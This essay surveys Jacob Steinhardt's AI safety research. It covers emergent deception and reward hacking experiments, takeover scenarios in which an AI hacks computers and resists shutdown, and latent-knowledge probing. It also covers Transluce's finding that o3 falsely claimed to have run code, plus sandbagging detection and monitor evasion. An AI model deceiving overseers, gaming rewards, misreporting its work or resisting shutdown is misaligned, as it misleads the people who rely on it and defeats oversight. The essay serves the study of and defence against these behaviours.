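Steinhardt found these reasons persuasive against the story as written, but they didn't reassure him. They don't rule out a model going wrong in a similar way. The first reason adds to the worry, because if both kinds of model score equally well, the result depends on which solutions training happens to favour, and nobody knows how to predict that.

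Steinhardt compared the situation with the first nuclear reactor. A 56-layer pile of uranium did nothing, but a 57-layer pile would have killed everyone nearby if left alone. Enrico Fermi could build it safely because he understood the physics, measured the reaction as the pile grew, and had cadmium rods to slow the reaction down. AI developers have neither the theory nor the measurements. Steinhardt wanted to get them by inspecting models' internal representations and studying "drives", lasting tendencies that work somewhat like hunger or curiosity in people.

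### How far experiments can be trusted

In the last main essay of the series, Steinhardt defended experiments on current models, noting that some findings have held through every qualitative change so far. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny alterations to an image can fool a neural network. As far as he knew, this had been true of every network since, and training on altered examples had partly fixed the problem each time. He also pointed to the biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Their work helped to found molecular biology, and much of it applied to humans, although many of their colleagues had thought these viruses too simple to be informative.

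Steinhardt believed that networks generalize in fairly natural ways. He rated them about 8 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour in unfamiliar situations and 10 is exactly the intended behaviour. If that is right, "do what people actually want" is one of a small number of ways a model might generalize from its training, and developers need only a little more information to select it. But they can't get this information from the model's outputs alone, because a deceptive model's outputs look fine. He hoped that better tools for looking inside models would provide it.

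One reader replied that the biologists already knew a lot about humans, whereas AI researchers are more like aliens who have seen only bacteria and must guess what people are like. Such aliens might conclude that people reproduce by splitting in two. This objection weakens the biological analogy more than the evidence from ML, where the findings had already held up through real changes. Steinhardt acknowledged that his argument was limited, because an AI much smarter than people could deliberately distort the measurements. He wanted to prevent such a system from arising, because he thought that by then it would be too late to fix the problem.

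In early 2023, Steinhardt offered two principles for predicting emergence. The first is that an ability that would lower a model's training loss will probably appear eventually, even if current models show little of it. The second is that complex strategies replace simple ones as models and data grow. For example, writing out intermediate reasoning makes small models worse at many problems and large models better, because only the large ones can get through several steps without a mistake.

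Steinhardt applied both principles to deception, which he defined as misleading a supervisor because this earns at least as much reward as doing the task. The definition requires no intent. Suppose that human raters give a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, an undetected deception 6.5 and a detected one 1. If deception succeeds with probability *p*, it pays when

6.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 6, which means *p* > 10/11, or about 91%.

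A model that could fool the raters 90% of the time would never try, but at 92% it always would. In practice the odds vary from question to question, so the change would be more gradual. Even so, developers might see little serious deception until a model was already very good at it. Steinhardt thought it more likely than not that emergent deception and emergent long-term planning would both lead to reward hacking in future models.

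### Experiments on reward hacking

He already had some experimental evidence on how reward hacking grows as agents become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID response, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured how well the agents did on the true reward.

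The proxies had three kinds of flaw. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road network. The researchers mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by factors of 100 to 10,000. As checks, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its information.

In one traffic task, cars join a busy highway from a ramp. The true objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. For example, if merging slows all 20 cars to 18 metres a second, the average is 18. If one car instead stays stopped and the other 19 drive at 20, the average is 19, but the stopped car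 never finishes its commute.

As networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Four of those five falls were phase transitions, in which the reward dropped sharply and the agent's behaviour changed. The true reward fell for one of the four proxies with wrong weights and three of the four that measured the wrong quantity. This fits the intuition that leaving something out is worse than undervaluing it, though nine cases are too few to establish it.

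The researchers designed the proxies to be flawed, so these figures don't estimate how often reward hacking happens in practice. Whether an agent has misbehaved can also depend on the definition of the true reward. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Many epidemiologists might call this good policy, but it counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see the danger.

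The traffic result is harder to dismiss, and it shows a problem for monitoring, since someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of what the larger ones would do. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task in which a program compares a new agent with a trusted one and flags suspicious behaviour. Changes aren't always sharp, however. Steinhardt's 2023 essay cites work by Gao and colleagues in which the hacking of a learned reward increased smoothly with more training.

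These agents acquired their hacks during training. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), which Pan and Steinhardt wrote with two colleagues, concerns language models whose parameters no longer change. A model's output affects the world, and the results return to the model as new input. This can cause reward hacking through two mechanisms:

- Output refinement: the model keeps revising its work in response to feedback. An agent asked to increase engagement on Twitter can look at its earlier posts and make the next ones more controversial, which raises engagement and toxicity together.
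- Policy refinement: the model changes its overall approach, for example by finding a harmful way around an obstacle that had stopped its first attempt.

A static test gives a model a fixed set of inputs and scores each response once. It misses both mechanisms because the harm develops over repeated rounds of feedback.

### Complex systems and catastrophe

Feedback is also central to *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control*, an essay that Steinhardt wrote with help from GPT-4. A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that adjust to their surroundings and to each other. Attempts to control one often backfire, as when a city builds highways to relieve congestion and the new roads attract so many drivers that congestion gets worse. Such systems can also behave as if they had goals that nobody chose. During parts of the COVID pandemic, people took fewer precautions when cases fell and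 more when cases rose, which kept the rate of spread roughly constant and made many policies less effective.

Steinhardt expected neural networks to develop similar problems, and drew practical advice from the comparison. He advised developers not to start with careless human raters and improve them gradually, because a model could learn to fool the careless ones and then improve its deception in small steps. With good oversight from the start, successful deception would require a large change all at once. He also suggested training models to pursue limited aims, and not building some systems at all.

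A network's neurons are not agents, unlike the people in a city, but Steinhardt replied that groups of neurons might come to act like agents and that a deployed model interacts with people and companies anyway. He acknowledged that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks. A critical reader noted that most of his examples involve a single attempt at control, whereas a government can learn from failure and try again. This is a good objection for traffic but a weaker one for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

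Steinhardt described such failures in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), published that November. The essay imagines "GPT2030++", which has the abilities he had forecast for GPT2030 and can also plan and make decisions at a human level. His median date for such a system was 2035. He gave four scenarios:

1. A user leaves a model gathering information for weeks. The habit overrides its safety training, and it hacks into other computers for more processing power, then attacks infrastructure so that people can't shut it down.
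2. Companies compete by making their AI systems more ruthless. One system sells cheap household robots with a hidden weapon and uses them to eliminate its competitors and anyone who resists.
3. A government launches a cyberattack with an AI that copies itself. Some copies lose their restrictions, spread to a large share of the world's computers and phones, and keep defeating every repair.
4. Terrorists steal an AI model with expert knowledge of biology and use it to develop a virus deadlier than natural ones.

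Steinhardt put the probability that "something like" each scenario is possible at between 3% and 20%. For a scenario to happen, a system would also have to attempt it and succeed. He found the second and third scenarios the most plausible, then the first, then the fourth.

Checking the details moderately lowered his estimate of the danger. Two biologists thought the exact virus scenario was probably infeasible, but that there were more likely routes to a virus that killed 1% to 10% of humanity. Engineers told him that running a large model on hijacked home computers would be about 1,000 times less efficient than on specialized hardware. By his figures, the AI in the first scenario would then need at least ten times as much computing power as the largest network of hijacked computers he could project. He thought smaller data centres were a more realistic target.

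The hacking skill in these scenarios looks less speculative now that AI systems have broken into hardened simulated networks. Other steps remain doubtful. One reader pointed out a tension in the first scenario, where the model gathers information because it is continuing an established pattern, yet invents entirely new ways to do so. Another doubted that any single agent could become such a threat. This reader expected people to hand economic power to many AI systems over several years, and those systems to then use it to gain political power.

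## Finding out what models know and do, from latent knowledge to Transluce, 2022 to 2026

In his essays, Steinhardt had argued that researchers must look inside models, because a deceptive model's answers would seem fine. Burns, Ye and two colleagues, including Steinhardt, tried to do this for simple questions in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally, whether or not its answers reflect it. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may write falsehoods that the raters miss. People can't correct such errors when they don't know the right answers, so the researchers looked for a method that works without being given those answers.

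### Contrast-Consistent Search

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both versions and record its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the Yes versions from each Yes version, and do the same for No. This removes most of the difference that comes merely from the last word.
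4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true.

The probe learns without an answer key. If it gives the Yes version a probability *p*⁺ and the No version *p*⁻, its loss on that question is

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. But a probe that always answered 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term measures confidence. It is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

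| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The top and bottom rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss can't be used to determine which of the probe's outputs means yes. Burns and colleagues measured the probe's accuracy under both interpretations and reported the higher figure, though they also described a way to choose between the interpretations without labels.

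They tested CCS with six language models on ten datasets, but left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on nine of the datasets. Across the other five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after a correction that balanced the two possible answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

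In the test closest to the paper's purpose, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, applied to the same model's activations, rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model copying mistakes, which is very different from a model trying to deceive someone.

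### Truth is not the only consistent feature

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe could give the Yes version 1 and the No version 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its loss would be exactly zero. The proof only shows that such probes exist, though. A simple probe may not be able to produce these outputs, and training may not find one that does.

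So Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice. They took film reviews that CCS could sort into positive and negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and in many runs the probe sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. (The researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.) CCS apparently finds whatever stands out most. Its answers were also similar to those of principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and makes no use of consistency.

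*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) helps explain why. On three sets of factual statements, the confidence term alone gave average accuracies of 96% to 100%, while the consistency term alone gave 64% to 70%. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in carefully written pairs, truth is often what varies most. When truth stands out less, the result depends on the probe's random starting point. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 71% over 30 starting points, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

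Real uses may well be the difficult kind. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods could identify which political statements were factually correct. CCS and nearly every other method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Nobody would notice such a failure in practice, because people would only use these methods when they lacked the right answers.

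Other methods do better than CCS on ordinary benchmarks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS. But when Canavan and colleagues tried a method that has similar accuracy and needs less compute, it also sorted the statements by politics.

Probes do better when researchers can train them on some correct answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, and probes could usually still read the correct answer from the middle layers. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) told eight models to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly and used a probe to find the option each model recognised as correct. The probe was right 70% to 87% of the time, compared with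 25% for guessing. The main version of the probe needs questions that the model has already answered correctly, and Dingeto concedes that a model trained to hide its recognition could defeat it.

Burns and colleagues were therefore right that models often represent the correct answer internally while giving a wrong one. Their more ambitious goal was to find the correct answer without using any known answers, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably.

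### Transluce and its first tools

A probe like this answers one kind of question, and a researcher has to set it up and check it. In October 2024, Steinhardt started the nonprofit Transluce with Sarah Schwettmann, now its chief scientist, to hand much of that work to AI. Transluce's founding letter gave two reasons. First, models, their training data and their range of possible behaviours are too large for people to examine by hand, so researchers should train AI agents to examine and explain them. Second, companies have a commercial interest in finding their own models safe, so outsiders need open tools to check those models.

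Transluce released three tools that month:

- An automatic system for describing what individual neurons, the small units of a network, respond to.
- Investigator agents, AI models that search for prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour in the subject model, the model under examination.
- Monitor, an interface that shows which groups of neurons are active during a conversation and lets the user suppress them.

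One early user asked a Llama model how many r's there are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed active neurons related to Indian rupees, abbreviated "Rs". When the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. The example demonstrates the tool well, but the user knew the right answer and could stop as soon as the model gave it.

### False claims by o3

Monitor requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models, but conversations are easier to obtain. In April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, including Steinhardt, published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, a study of an OpenAI reasoning model that Transluce had tested before its release. They found that o3 often claimed to have done things it had not done.

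The researchers first noticed this in their own conversations with o3. They then had an AI investigator hold many more conversations with it, asking for things that would normally require running code, and used AI to search the transcripts for false claims. o3 had no tool for running code in these tests, so any claim that it had run code was false. The researchers also tested other OpenAI models for comparison.

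In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model gave a number, claimed to have checked it with a program, and blamed a copying mistake when the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime. In another, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop. It often defended such made-up claims at length. OpenAI's reasoning models made them more often than its ordinary GPT models.

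The researchers suggested several causes. Some could affect any chatbot: models make things up, tend to go along with what users assume, and may earn high ratings for claims that raters can't check. Others apply particularly to reasoning models:

- Training that rewards only a correct final answer gives a model no reason to admit that it can't solve a problem, since a guess will sometimes be right.
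- A model that used code tools in training may behave as if it still had them.
- OpenAI's system discarded the model's private reasoning after each turn. If a user then asked how it had reached an answer, the model had no record to consult, so it had to admit this or invent an explanation.

The missing reasoning could account for the cover stories, but it doesn't explain why the model made a false claim in the first place. OpenAI could have tested these ideas by changing the training or keeping the reasoning, which Transluce had no way to do. Because the investigators were looking for false claims, their results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

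Transluce now sells and shares its methods for reading transcripts as Docent, a tool that searches large collections of AI agents' transcripts for patterns. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes using the tool to find, in under an hour, that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex probably scored below its predecessor on the benchmark because it ran out of time more often, in 49% of attempts compared with 29%.

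### Questions as Python programs

The researchers could identify o3's false claims fairly easily because they knew it couldn't run code. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) set out a plan for an AI assistant that could answer harder questions, such as whether a model has an aim it wouldn't disclose. The plan is to write each question as a Python program that runs an experiment on the subject model and outputs the result.

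His example concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test:

1. One AI model writes 20 tasks of a given kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. The subject model attempts each task twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without it.
3. Another AI model, the judge, rates the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program subtracts the average score with the label from the average without it. It outputs the kind of task and whether the gap is more than 1.5 points.

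The assistant would train on a huge number of such programs, many derived from published research, and learn to predict any of a program's outputs from the others. Told that the gap is more than 1.5, it could then work backwards and suggest kinds of task likely to produce such a gap, which would be candidate cases of sandbagging. Later training would teach it to reason about harder cases and to turn questions in ordinary English into programs.

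Steinhardt writes that this training data "can never be 'wrong'", because anyone can get the true output by running the program. This is a real advantage over human labels, which can be mistaken, and over CCS, which had no labels at all. But the output is only true of the program, and the program may not capture the question. In the sandbagging example, it could go wrong in several ways:

- The label might make the model more cautious. It would then refuse or hedge more, and the judge might rate those replies as less skilful even though the model was doing its best.
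- A model that recognised the tasks as tests without the label would underperform both times, leaving almost no gap.
- The judge might miss subtle mistakes, which are exactly what a capable model would make if it wanted to underperform unnoticed.
- The threshold of 1.5 is a choice. A consistent drop of one point would not count.

The gap can also arise by chance. Suppose the label has no effect, but the score on a given task has a standard deviation of two points from one attempt to the next. With 20 tasks, the gap will still be more than 1.5 points about once in a hundred experiments. If real sandbagging is rarer than that, most cases the assistant finds will be false positives.

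The plan covers some of this. People would run the code themselves and examine the data, and repeating an experiment with new tasks should expose the flukes. Steinhardt also limits his claim to well-defined questions and has the assistant help define them. But somebody still has to judge whether a program measures what they care about. The program is a proxy, like the cleaning robot's reward in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and an assistant could become very good at predicting the results of a poor test.

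### Training a model to report on itself

A different approach is to train a model to answer questions about its own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries this with Qwen3.6-27B. Transluce hosts the code. Steinhardt is not an author, but the researchers thank him for discussions and feedback.

They added a new role, the *observer*, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer is the same model as the assistant, so it has access to the computation behind the assistant's replies, but its training rewards only accuracy about what the assistant does. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant falsely claims to have run some code and repeats the claim when the user asks about it. The observer correctly reports that the assistant did not run the code.

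For some of the training questions, the observer had to predict how the assistant would respond to a request, and the researchers checked the predictions against real responses. For others, they gave the assistant a secret instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to infer it from the reply.

They then tested the observer on five kinds of problem not in its training, including flattery, lying under pressure and reward hacking. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

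| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| A stronger model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A separate model interpreting the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

For these scores, the observer answered immediately. When it reasoned first and then stated a probability, it scored only 0.823, about the same as an outside model reading the transcript (0.822). The researchers suspect that the answer format lowered the score, since a stated figure such as 20% is coarser than the probabilities the model computes internally. The format may explain part of the drop, but outside monitoring scored almost the same in both formats.

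To test whether sharing the assistant's internals helps, the researchers trained two larger models on the observer's data. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This supports the idea that the observer has an advantage, but both models also did worse than an outside monitor without that training, so the data may not have suited them.

The study covers one model, and its reward hacking test has only 40 examples. The researchers didn't compare the observer with monitoring of a model's written reasoning. They also didn't test the observer on a model with a hidden objective, the case closest to deceptive alignment. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

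### Transluce as an outside evaluator

Transluce also publishes its own evaluations. Its *Research* page lists a mental health evaluation, announced in August 2026, and two reports on AI agents' conduct online, published that September. One report described early "rogue" activity, including hacking attempts, and the other described agents that appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites.

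Such reports cover behaviour that laboratory tests may miss, but they rely on reconstructing it from traces. Two October posts by volunteers list both the model and its operator as unknown. In cases like these, it is hard to tell whether an agent went beyond its instructions or followed them.

Evaluators can learn more from inside a company. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance*, more than 200 people in September 2026 signed the forum's open letter calling on all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them.

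On 13 November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a first attempt. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine its tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will see models' raw reasoning, many past transcripts and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI is not paying Transluce but covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which could be the most important. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control of the report, can reveal which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the full version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

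Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. No money came directly from AI companies, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026.

The policy gives funders no editorial control and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. When Transluce reports findings on a model, it must also disclose whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or employees of either. Transluce will therefore have to say in its report on OpenAI that far more of its money came from employees of a rival.

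But these rules can't remove Transluce's dependence on its donors. If Anthropic's employees stopped giving, Transluce would lose almost a third of its income, and its managers know this even if no donor complains. The donations came from employees' "personal holdings". If these include company shares, the money available for future gifts also depends on how well the companies do. The published figure may understate the connection, because the policy counts only people who were employees when they gave and leaves out former employees who still own shares.

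Payment from the companies themselves would create a more direct conflict, and few other donors may care as much about this work. Nothing in the policy or the funding figures suggests that donors have influenced a result. Still, Transluce's founders argued that companies can't be the main judges of their own safety because of their commercial interests. By that standard, an evaluator that gets 38% of its revenue from those companies' employees needs others to check its work.
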